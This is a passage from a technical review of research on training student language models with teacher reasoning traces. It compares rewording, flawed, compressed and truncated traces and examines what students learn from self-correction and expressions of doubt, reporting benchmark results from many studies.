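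So the fall in average perplexity is probably too small to explain the gains. Rewording may have removed a few very unexpected tokens, which would barely affect the average, or it may have changed something other than familiarity. In the example in *Shape of Thought*, the problem is to find the probability that a random point in a square lies within one unit of the center. Unlike the human solution, the reworded one states the formula for the area of a circle before using it and ends with a "Final Answer" line, in nearly the form the test prompt specifies. If the other examples are similar, the reworded set also taught the student how to present its answers.

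Rewording helps even without a stronger model. Ren and colleagues had Mistral-7B reword human GSM8K solutions itself and kept the 73.7% of its versions that still had the right answer. Mistral-7B scored 51.0% after training on these, compared with 43.4% after training on the full set of original solutions.

### Familiar wording with bad reasoning

Familiar wording can't make up for bad reasoning. *Shape of Thought* prompted the teacher to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas at every step. One problem says that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The researchers then trained Gemma-2-2B on different mixtures of flawed and correct traces.

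| Training set | MATH500 score | Difference from human solutions | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | – | 0.86 |
| Correct traces | 23 | +6 | 0.57 |
| 25% fully flawed | 18 | +1 | 0.55 |
| 50% fully flawed | 14 | −3 | 0.59 |
| 75% fully flawed | 12 | −5 | 0.58 |
| 100% fully flawed | 8 | −9 | 0.59 |

The starting loss was almost the same for every set of model traces, but the students' scores differed by up to 15 points. The student trained only on flawed traces did worse than the untrained model, which solved 12% without examples in its prompt. The human solutions had a much higher loss than the half-flawed mixture but produced a better student.

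Training on ordinary wrong traces gave a score of 19%, close to the score for the mixture with 25% flawed traces. The ordinary wrong traces probably contain a good deal of sound reasoning. When the researchers read ten of the teacher's wrong traces, they found only minor problems in six. They also found faulty reasoning in four of ten traces with correct answers. One of these was for a problem about choosing four courses, including English and at least one in mathematics. The trace counts the same three combinations three times and gets 9, which happens to be the right answer.

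On Countdown, training on correct traces produced roughly twice the score of training on wrong ones. Wrong traces kept only 23% to 36% of the gain over the untrained model, whereas Yu and colleagues found that they kept almost 95% in mathematics. The difference may arise because solving a Countdown puzzle depends on finding an expression that hits the target and recognizing when one does, and a student that trains on wrong traces sees many searches that stop at the wrong number. In one wrong trace, the target is 57 and the available numbers are 50, 42, 63 and 86, but the final expression is 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31.

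### Missing steps and missing search

Human solutions may also be poor training data because they leave out both the search for the answer and routine steps that a reader can fill in. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) argue that a model trained on such solutions learns to skip steps it needs.

Results from Ren and colleagues partly support this explanation. They had GPT-4 add detailed steps to the human solutions and compared these with answers it wrote from scratch. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 43.4% when trained on the original solutions, 50.6% with the added steps and 59.7% with GPT-4's own answers. On algebra, the scores were 20.6%, 22.3% and 30.2%. The added steps closed a little under half of the gap on GSM8K and less than a fifth of it on algebra. The expanded algebra solutions were also about 50% longer than GPT-4's own answers,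 so a lack of detail can't explain the whole gap.

Mendes and colleagues tested a harder case, using 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, along with solutions from an online mathematics community. Training directly on the human solutions made the model worse. They then showed the model each solution and had it write out the reasoning in full, as if it were solving the problem for the first time. The new traces were about four times as long, but training on them with the standard loss still hurt performance on new problems. Because the model had been shown each solution, it sometimes forced its reasoning toward the known ending. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with traces that a teacher wrote after seeing the answer.

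The expanded traces helped only after Mendes and colleagues changed the loss. They used two frozen copies of the student. One was given the full human solution, and the other was given only the final answer and a list of intermediate numbers. At each token, training moved the student's probabilities towards those of the first copy and, with a tenth of the weight, away from those of the second. This discourages steps that seem plausible only when the results are already known. On a set of 400 olympiad problems, the share that the student solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 33.5% to 37.8%. Its success rate on a single attempt fell from 6.8% to 6.4%, so the training increased the number of problems it could sometimes solve without making it more reliable.

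Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, got similar results with a newer student, Qwen3-4B. They gave it parts of human olympiad solutions as hints, but had it reason from the beginning in its own way. They then trained it on the correct traces from these attempts and on correct traces it had written without hints. It did much better than a copy trained directly on the human solutions, both before and after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it also beat a copy that had first been trained only on traces written without hints. The human solutions therefore contained ideas the student could use, but it learned them better from traces in its own words.

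The lack of search in human solutions is a less likely explanation for the results in *Shape of Thought*. The paper's teacher was not a reasoning model, and its example traces mostly go straight through the steps, much as the human solutions do. Search could matter more when human solutions are compared with long traces from a reasoning model.

### Can experts write long reasoning themselves?

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked people to write the missing reasoning. Their volunteers were former competition solvers who had become students, professors and engineers. They wrote solutions to 50 contest problems and revised them three times:

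- In the first version, they described their thinking in detail, under instructions not to copy the style of reasoning models.
- The second added headings for each phase, such as "But wait..." for an obstacle and "Let's try another approach".
- The third added simple special cases near the start, a technique that teachers use with human students.
- The fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, instead of stating conclusions before the reasons.

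The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on each version and on 50 traces of similar length from QwQ-32B-Preview. They tested the students on 256 recent contest problems, with 64 attempts per problem.

| Training examples | Average tokens | Average score | Score by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human, version 2 | 2,840 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human, version 3 | 3,088 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
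| Human, version 4 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| QwQ traces | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |

The writers could reproduce the length, typical phrases and visible stages of a model's trace, but their solutions were still much less effective as training data, and revising them didn't help. The student did about as well with no training and 20 QwQ traces in its prompt, scoring 5.4%, as it did after training on the human-written solutions. After training on 50 QwQ traces with wrong answers, it scored 21.2%, so the advantage of the model traces didn't come from being correct.

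Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style was part of the problem, since several people wrote the solutions. When they had a chat model edit the fourth version, the average score rose to 7.8% with one prompt and 10.0% with another. The increase fits their explanation, but the second prompt also cut the average length to 1,367 tokens, so the improvement may have come from removing repetition. A better test would have one person write all the solutions.

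The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, may also have put the human solutions at a disadvantage. Du and colleagues chose it by testing several values on the QwQ traces, then used the same value for every set. The choice can make a large difference, since the student trained on QwQ traces scored only 6.5% at a rate ten times higher.

Even in the fourth version, the writers reconstructed a plausible order of discovery rather than recording their own search and its dead ends as they worked. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a transcript of someone thinking aloud would teach a student model better than a solution written to look like one.

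## Do longer traces teach more?

Long traces are expensive because they make up most of the text in a typical training set, and students trained on them write long answers. When researchers shorten a teacher's traces to save money, the student nearly always gets worse. Yet a teacher that writes shorter traces in the first place can produce students that are just as good, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

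Besides compressing or truncating a trace, researchers can delete it and train the student on the answer alone. They can also replace it with post-thinking text, the tidy explanation a reasoning model usually writes for the user after its trace. For the problem of making 19 from 3, 5 and 8, this text might be "Multiply 3 by 8 to get 24, then subtract 5."

### Raw traces and compressed traces

*Compress-Distill* has the broadest comparison. The researchers collected about 283,000 correct traces from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and about 282,000 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Two chat models, Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Ministral-3-14B, each rewrote every trace, instructed to keep the essential steps, key insights and final answer. Llama cut the Qwen traces to 14.2% of their original length, and Ministral cut them to 8.6%. The original gpt-oss traces were about half as long as the Qwen ones, and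 they shrank to 21.0% with Llama and 14.7% with Ministral.

The researchers trained four students and tested them on mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and general knowledge, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The table gives the overall percentage correct for students trained on the Qwen teacher's traces.

| Student and training method | Raw | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral | Truncated | Answer only |
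|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, full | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, full | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, full | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 76.9 | – |

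Raw traces produced the best student in every row, and in all seven of the same comparisons with the gpt-oss teacher. They beat the better-scoring compressed version by 2.2 to 8.3 points.

Compression errors probably explain little of this. The researchers had gpt-oss-120B compare each compressed trace with its original, and it rated 98% faithful. However, its instructions allowed a faithful trace to omit false starts and repetition, so the rating doesn't show whether those omissions hurt the student.

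The amount of training text may explain more. Each student was trained on its examples only once, which meant 635 million tokens for the raw Qwen traces but 102 million or 74 million for the compressed versions. The researchers didn't train any student on compressed traces for longer to make up the difference.

Another test of length, comparing the two teachers, suggests that longer traces don't always teach more. The raw gpt-oss traces were about half as long as the raw Qwen traces, but students trained on them scored as well or better in all seven comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 75.4% after full fine-tuning on gpt-oss traces and 71.5% on Qwen traces. Part of that difference comes from the token limit, which cut off 6.1% of the model's answers after training on Qwen traces and 1.8% after training on gpt-oss traces. The teachers also differ in ways other than trace length.

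The token limit also produced the one clear exception, where compressed traces worked better than raw ones. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.2% after full fine-tuning on Llama's compressed versions of the Qwen traces, compared with 67.1% on the raw ones. The researchers attribute this to long symbolic solutions that hit the limit before reaching an answer.

### Truncated traces and bare answers

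A compressed trace might work only because it is a short sample of the original. To test this, the researchers cut each raw Qwen trace to the same number of tokens as Ministral's version and kept the correct answer after the cut. On overall scores, truncation did reasonably well with the larger students, and it beat Ministral's compression for Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B.

Those scores are misleading because most of the questions are multiple choice, and a capable student can answer many of them with little reasoning. After LoRA training on bare answers, Qwen3.5-9B scored 78.1% overall but only 31.9% in mathematics. The mathematics scores after full fine-tuning show a much larger loss from truncation.

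| Student | Raw | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral | Truncated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64.1 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 37.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.4 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 61.5 | 36.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94.6 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 45.3 | – |

At the same length, then, a rewritten trace teaches mathematics far better than the opening of the original. Yet the students' final training loss was lower on the truncated traces than on Ministral's rewrites in every comparison, so low loss did not indicate good training data here.

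The answer-only students' failures often had little to do with reasoning. After full fine-tuning, both Qwen students wrote until they hit the token limit on 99.9% of questions, and Llama-3.1-8B typically stopped after two tokens. The researchers suspect that these models need a different training setup to learn to answer directly. The LoRA results are therefore a fairer guide to what students can do without traces, although they are also well below the results with raw traces.

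### The price of the extra accuracy

Students trained on raw traces score higher but use many more tokens on every question. The table shows this trade-off for Qwen3.5-9B after full fine-tuning.

| Training traces | Percentage correct | Average tokens per answer | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher, raw | 86.6 | 1,814 | 635 |
| Qwen teacher, compressed by Llama | 83.4 | 223 | 102 |
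| Qwen teacher, compressed by Ministral | 81.7 | 232 | 74 |
| gpt-oss teacher, raw | 86.6 | 924 | 315 |
| gpt-oss teacher, compressed by Llama | 83.0 | 192 | 81 |

Suppose each student answers 1,000 questions. The one trained on raw Qwen traces gets 866 right and writes about 1.81 million tokens. The one trained on Llama's compressed versions gets 834 right with about 223,000 tokens. The extra 32 correct answers therefore take about 1.59 million more tokens, or roughly 50,000 each, whereas the compressed-trace student averages about 270 tokens per correct answer. With the gpt-oss teacher, each extra correct answer takes about 20,000 tokens. The extra tokens may be worthwhile for a difficult medical question but wasteful for a chatbot that answers simple ones.

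*Compress-Distill* weighs accuracy against length by reporting accuracy per thousand tokens, which is about eight times higher for the student trained on Llama's versions of the Qwen traces than for the one trained on the raw traces. This ratio rewards short answers too heavily to be used alone. The student that scores highest on it among those trained on the Qwen teacher's data is Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA and without traces, which writes two tokens per question and gets 41% of the questions wrong.

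Compression also reduces the compute needed for training. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B took 26.7 GPU-hours on the raw Qwen traces, 4.1 on the traces compressed by Llama-3.3-70B and 3.0 on those compressed by Ministral. The compression itself took 66.5 GPU-hours with Llama and 9.2 with Ministral. Counting only training, a developer would need to train about three such students to save as much compute as Llama's compression used, but only one for Ministral's. Compression also saves compute on every question the student answers, so those savings grow with use.

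### Students copy the length of their training traces

These savings depend on students writing about as much as they saw in training. In *Compress-Distill*, Llama's versions of the Qwen traces averaged 1,008 characters, and the students trained on them wrote a median of 1,004 to 1,085 characters of reasoning, whether they had 0.8 billion parameters or 20 billion. Ministral's versions averaged 613 characters, and the students trained on those wrote 685 to 745.

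Students also write shorter traces when researchers delete individual tokens from the training traces. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) pruned traces by repeatedly deleting the token whose removal least reduced a model's probability for the remaining trace and the answer. Students trained on the pruned traces wrote proportionally shorter ones.

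Truncated traces are an exception. Qwen3.5-9B wrote a median of 316 tokens of reasoning after full fine-tuning on them, compared with 148 after training on Ministral's compressed versions, even though both sets had the same number of tokens. This is probably because a compressed trace ends when it reaches a result, so the student can learn to stop there, while a truncated trace ends at an arbitrary point without any sign in the text that the end is near.

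Cutting off a student's reasoning at inference time doesn't reliably save tokens either. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then stopped its reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. The student compensated by writing a longer explanation afterward. The researchers also gradually shortened the traces during training, hoping the student would learn to do the missing steps without writing them down. This method had worked on simple tasks but helped little with competition mathematics.

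### Training on the first half

Truncation looks much better in *Distilling the Essence* by Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025). They joined each problem, trace and answer into one text and kept only the first half of its tokens. The texts came from five public datasets, four with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and one from QwQ-32B-Preview. The students were Qwen3 base models, which learned both to predict the text and to match the probabilities that a larger Qwen3 model gave to each token.

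Across 30 comparisons, students trained on only the first half of each text scored, on average, 91% as high on AIME as students trained on the full texts. With the OpenThoughts data, for example, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 32.2% on AIME 2024 after training on first halves and 33.5% with full texts. Halving the texts also cut training time by about half and, in one setup, reduced peak memory from 68.2 to 36.6 gigabytes.

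The 91% is a share of the final score, which is larger than the share of the improvement. For example, if a student scored 10% before training, 20% after training on full texts and 18% after training on first halves, training on first halves would keep 90% of the score but only 80% of the gain. The results cover only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students, because the smaller ones hardly improved even with full texts.

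Chen and colleagues think the first half is enough because it usually contains the solution. They had GPT-5.1 find where the correct answer first appeared in 100 traces from each dataset. On average, this was 41% to 56% of the way through the trace, and in many examples the rest was mostly checking and restatement. If this explained the result, students should keep more of their score on datasets where the answer appears earlier. The table, which averages their results for each dataset, shows no such pattern.

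| Dataset | Training examples | Where the answer first appears | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts | 40,000 | 43% | 97% |
| Nemotron | 16,000 | 56% | 93% |
| Bespoke | 8,000 | 42% | 91% |
| Synthetic-1 | 16,000 | 41% | 90% |
| SkyT1 | 8,000 | 54% | 84% |

Nemotron students did well even though the answer usually came after the cut. The share kept seems to follow the number of examples at least as closely, though five datasets are too few to establish either pattern.

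Students trained on only the second half did far worse than those trained on the first. But the problem statement is at the beginning of the text, so students given only the second half had to learn from reasoning that starts in the middle, about a problem they couldn't see. The comparison therefore doesn't fairly test whether the useful reasoning comes early. A better test would show the student the whole text and calculate the loss only on the second half. Chen and colleagues used this masking method in another experiment, which compared the problem, trace and answer as training targets. Students did well whenever the loss included the trace, and did worst when it covered only the answer.

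### When a broken trace is worse than none

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a student to use websites. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, carried out tasks such as finding an order in a shop's records, and wrote some reasoning before each click or other action. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 2,322 successful attempts and tested it on 381 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites.

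The student completed 41.5% of the tasks after training on full reasoning, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. When the researchers cut each block of reasoning to 500 characters, about half the average length, the student completed 31.0%, the same as before training. With a limit of 250 characters, it completed 26.8%.

The difference between no reasoning and the 500-character version is about ten tasks, which could easily be chance. The 250-character version is about 26 tasks behind no reasoning, which is less likely to be chance. *Compress-Distill* has a larger gap in the same direction for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 41.7% after LoRA training on truncated traces and 59.0% after training on bare answers. But truncated traces beat bare answers for the other two students trained with LoRA.

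Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learns to stop mid-thought. The training examples also contain an action that the visible reasoning doesn't support. Suppose the teacher considers opening the customer list, realizes that the order history would be better, and clicks on that. If the trace is cut off after the first idea, the student sees reasoning for opening the customer list followed by a click on the order history. To predict the click, it has to learn to give less weight to its own reasoning. An example with no reasoning at least pairs the page with the right action, with nothing misleading in between.

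This may also explain why cutting half the text did so little harm in *Distilling the Essence*. The cut removed the answer along with the end of the trace, so the student never saw unfinished reasoning followed by a conclusion. It learned how to begin a solution and had to finish using what it already knew. In the other two experiments, the correct answer or action came straight after the cut. The tasks and students also differ, so the explanation needs a direct test, such as truncating the same traces with and without the answer attached.

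### The explanation after the thinking

Post-thinking text avoids these breaks because the teacher writes it as a complete solution. Heddaya and colleagues compared it with other short training targets on competition mathematics and found that it gave the best balance of accuracy and number of tokens. It also beat generic summaries of the trace at the same length, possibly because it works through the problem, while a summary may only describe what the teacher did. A student can use "3 × 8 = 24, so subtract 5" as a step in its own solution, but "the solver tried several products before finding one that worked" doesn't help it calculate.

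Post-thinking text is the best short target, but it doesn't fully replace the trace. Li and colleagues' student did worse on AIME after training only on QwQ's written solutions than before that training. The student was already a capable chat model, so it may have had little to learn from short solutions.

### What length stands for

A longer trace gives the student more text to train on, and may break the solution into smaller steps or include more attempts and checks. It also leads the student to do more computation at test time, because students copy the length of their training traces. The experiments only partly separate the effects of these differences.

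The choice of text matters when its amount is fixed. Compressed traces beat truncated ones of the same length in mathematics, and Singh and Hakkani-Tür found a similar effect when pruning individual tokens. They compared their pruning method with four others, including random deletion, and it produced the best students at every trace length they tried. On grade-school arithmetic, it kept equations and symbols longest and tended to remove pronouns and other references early. The students were older 7-billion-parameter models that learned from short traces, so the same tokens may not be the most useful in a long trace.

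Test-time computation is harder to isolate. Each token a model writes requires another pass through its network, and later tokens can build on the result. Qwen3.5-9B used about eight times as many tokens after training on raw Qwen traces as after training on Llama's versions, so it may have done better partly because it used more computation. To check this, the compressed-trace student could answer each question eight times, using about as much computation in total, with the most common answer taken as final. Voting can make a large difference, as it did for Du and colleagues' students, though with 64 attempts.

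More thinking by the teacher doesn't help the student if it doesn't appear in the traces. Lù and Reddy also collected training data from Gemini 3 Pro with a larger thinking budget. The visible reasoning was no longer than before, and a student trained on this data completed 24.4% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for one trained on the low-budget data. They suspect more of the teacher's reasoning was hidden and the visible text was only a summary. The teacher also succeeded less often with the larger budget, which may explain some of the drop.

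None of these experiments separates the effect of smaller steps from that of additional attempts, since a compressor can merge steps and remove false starts in the same rewrite. Some of the removed text is dispensable. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that accuracy stays above 90% of its original level over a wide range of compression and then collapses. The collapse happens at heavier compression when the teacher writes long traces, which would make sense if those traces contain more repetition, and at lighter compression in mathematics than in general subjects. But text that looks redundant can still be useful. According to *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), compression that removes a model's expressions of uncertainty can make it worse at unfamiliar problems, even when every training answer is correct.

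## What does a student learn from self-correction in a trace?

Compression removes much of a trace's self-correction, the passages in which the teacher expresses doubt about a step, checks a result or abandons an approach. Students trained on more checking improve mainly because their first answers are better, rather than because they learn to catch their own mistakes.

Backtracking means abandoning or revising an earlier step, while a check tests a step without changing it. Both can happen before the writer has an answer. Reflection is the reasoning that comes after the first candidate answer. In the raw trace for making 19 from 3, 5 and 8, the switch from 5 × 8 to 3 × 8 is backtracking but not reflection, because the writer has no answer yet. The final "Check: 3, 8 and 5, once each" is reflection. It is also a confirmatory check, because the answer stays the same, whereas a corrective check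 replaces a wrong answer with a right one.

### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They used gpt-oss-120B to record every line in each trace that stated an answer or came within one trivial step of it, such as reducing a fraction. A program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong. Four people reviewed 426 of these candidates and judged about 94% to be genuine, but this review did not measure how many candidates the model missed.

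More than 90% of reflections kept the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Corrections are rare partly because most first answers are right. Qwen3-8B's first answer was right 81.2% of the time and its final answer 84.7%, so reflection corrected a net of nearly a fifth of its wrong first answers. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, trained on R1's data, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.4%, a net correction of only about 8% of wrong first answers. The models also tended to reflect more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH500 and 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024.

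### Training on more reflection

Kang and colleagues then tested what reflection adds to training data. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and had stated it more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, cut at the first through the sixth candidate answer, and had the original teacher write the final response after each cut so that the example ended naturally. They trimmed the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens each. The set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems, and the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405.

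The students were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how many points higher they scored, on average, when trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate instead of the first.

| Teacher | Total gain | From better first answers | From later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Better first answers accounted for 93% of the gain with Qwen3-8B's traces and 70% with R1's, so correction was not always negligible. Students trained on Qwen3-8B's traces used about as many tokens as before to reach a first answer, but wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after it.

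The extra text probably contained few or no corrections. Every trace in all six sets reached the right answer, which implies that the first candidate was already right and that the later ones repeated it. The students therefore got better at solving problems by reading confirmations of correct answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that a check often solves the problem in another way, so the student sees more methods. In the puzzle, for example, a writer could check the answer by adding 5 back to 19 and noticing that 24 is 3 × 8, which shows the student how to work backward from a target. The researchers did not test this explanation by comparing checks that use a new method with checks that repeat the old one.

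One experiment tested whether training on corrective traces teaches a student to correct its own mistakes. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers collected one trace in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and another in which it only confirmed a right one. They then built five training sets, using the corrective trace for between 0% and 100% of the problems. The Llama student scored 26.9% with no corrective traces and 26.6% with only corrective ones, while the Qwen student scored 44.1% with either set. When a candidate answer was wrong, the probability that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9% in every case.

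### Why imitation may not teach correction

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, offer an explanation. They treat problem-solving as a loop in which the model writes an attempt and then decides whether to stop or try again. Let *s* be the probability that an attempt is right, *a* the probability that the model accepts a right answer, and *r* the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If these probabilities stay the same in every round, then:

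accuracy = *s* × *a* / [1 − *s*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *s*)*r*]

The numerator is the probability that the model stops in a given round with a right answer, and the denominator is the probability that it stops in that round. Suppose that 20% of attempts are right and the model accepts every right answer. If it never rejects a wrong answer, its accuracy is 20%. If it rejects half of the wrong answers, its accuracy rises to 0.2 / (1 − 0.4), or 33%, even though the attempts are no better.

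The researchers argue that SFT mostly improves the attempts, because an attempt can run to hundreds of tokens and a decision to only a few, so decisions make up very little of the loss. In reinforcement learning, a single reward applies to the whole response, including its decisions. This argument is incomplete, because reinforcement learning also adds up its updates token by token, so long attempts still carry more weight. It may matter more that SFT only makes the teacher's text more probable, whereas reinforcement learning can also make a response less probable when the model has accepted a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning also lets the student practice on its own mistakes instead of seeing only the teacher's.

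To test the theory, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. They then gave it 100 problems at each of several other sizes. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Digits | Untrained | SFT without retries | SFT with retries | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 74 | 75 | 96 | 98 |
| 3 × 5 | 5 | 6 | 94 | 92 |
| 3 × 6 | 1 | 2 | 49 | 90 |
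| 3 × 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 72 |
| 3 × 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 34 |

Training on examples with retries helped a lot when the numbers were close in length to those in training. On longer numbers, the SFT student almost stopped rejecting wrong answers, while the model trained by reinforcement learning still rejected roughly half. The SFT student's first attempts also got worse faster than the other model's, so its failure to reject wrong answers explains only part of the gap between them.

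Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach correction either. Kang and colleagues compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Better first answers added 7.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 for the 32-billion one, while reflection added 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplication may be unusually good for learning self-correction, because a model can redo the calculation. When a model rechecks its answer to a competition problem, it can easily repeat the same mistaken idea.

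### Traces written with the solution in view

Measurements of reflection don't cover doubts that a writer expresses before reaching an answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* counts ten uncertainty markers, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check", anywhere in a trace. The researchers chose 100 problems that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student solved in one to four of eight attempts, then had the model answer them with different amounts of help in the prompt.

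| Help in the prompt | Solved (%) | Average tokens | Average uncertainty markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its trace | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its trace | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter text explains only part of the drop in markers. The rate also fell, from about 14 markers per thousand tokens when the model worked without help to fewer than five when it could see the full solution.

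The researchers explain this in terms of entropy (H), a measure of uncertainty. The information in a hint is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the right response, or H(right response | problem) − H(right response | problem, hint). When the hint is a full trace, little uncertainty remains, so the writer has little to doubt. In the puzzle, someone who has seen the solution starts with 3 × 8 and has no reason to try 3 × 5. A student trained on the resulting trace gets an example that starts with the right product, but at test time it doesn't have the solution that made the choice obvious. It may then choose a wrong product and continue just as confidently.

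The researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either without help or with the full solution in view.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

All the training responses were correct and written by the same model, but those written without help averaged about 12,000 tokens and those written in hindsight about 2,000. The hindsight student therefore trained on about a sixth as much text. It also probably did much less computation on each test problem, because students copy the length of their training traces. Either difference could explain the low scores, as could the loss of doubt. Lee and colleagues' experiment makes length a less likely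 explanation, since their student did well after training on unaided traces cut to the length of answer-led ones. However, their teacher saw only the final answer, not a full trace.

### Removing doubt without showing the solution

The researchers used reinforcement learning to suppress expressions of doubt without hindsight. Their method, GRPO, generates several responses to each problem and makes the better-than-average ones more probable. Each token has an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it. The researchers capped the advantage of every uncertainty marker at −0.5, so training discouraged these markers even in correct responses. The model performed worse than with ordinary GRPO.

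This is better evidence that doubt itself is useful, because no solution was visible. But the responses also became shorter, so the test still doesn't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length. Penalizing common words in correct responses may also disrupt training, whatever the words mean. A comparison run that penalized ten equally common neutral words would measure that disruption.

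A companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler method. The researchers told each of five models to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 correct responses, and fine-tuned the model on them. All five did worse on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter one from 80.0% to 43.3%. The other three, Qwen models without long-reasoning training, fell from between 13.3% and 16.7% to between 3.3% and 10.0%.

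The 32-billion-parameter model went from solving 24 of the 30 problems to solving 13, which is unlikely to be chance. The 7-billion-parameter model's drop, from 15 to 9, could more easily be chance. Training on its own responses doesn't seem to be the problem, since the same model lost only 3.8 points in the hindsight study after training on 800 of its ordinary responses. But telling a model to proceed without doubt probably also shortens its responses.

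Kim and colleagues also took failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models, cut them at various points, inserted an expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. This recovered around 15% of the failures. When they cut near the end and added nothing, the model almost never recovered. An expression of doubt can therefore change what a model writes next, even if it doesn't identify a mistake. Because the researchers used only failed attempts, the experiment doesn't show how often the same phrase would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

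False alarms are common in ordinary traces. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 judge cases in which reasoning models revisited a step without any visible error. On average, the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24% of these cases. The particular words seem to matter less than the reconsidering, since Li and colleagues found only a small loss after deleting "wait" and similar keywords from training traces.

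### When removing checks helps

If most doubts are false alarms, removing some of them might improve training data. In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces into reasoning steps and connecting phrases. They deleted different kinds of steps and trained two of DeepSeek's students, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, on the results. Deleting every verification step raised the Qwen student's average over five tests from 57.0% to 63.0%, and the Llama student's from 57.7% to 62.9%. Deleting all the reasoning steps reduced the averages to 18.1% and 10.4%.

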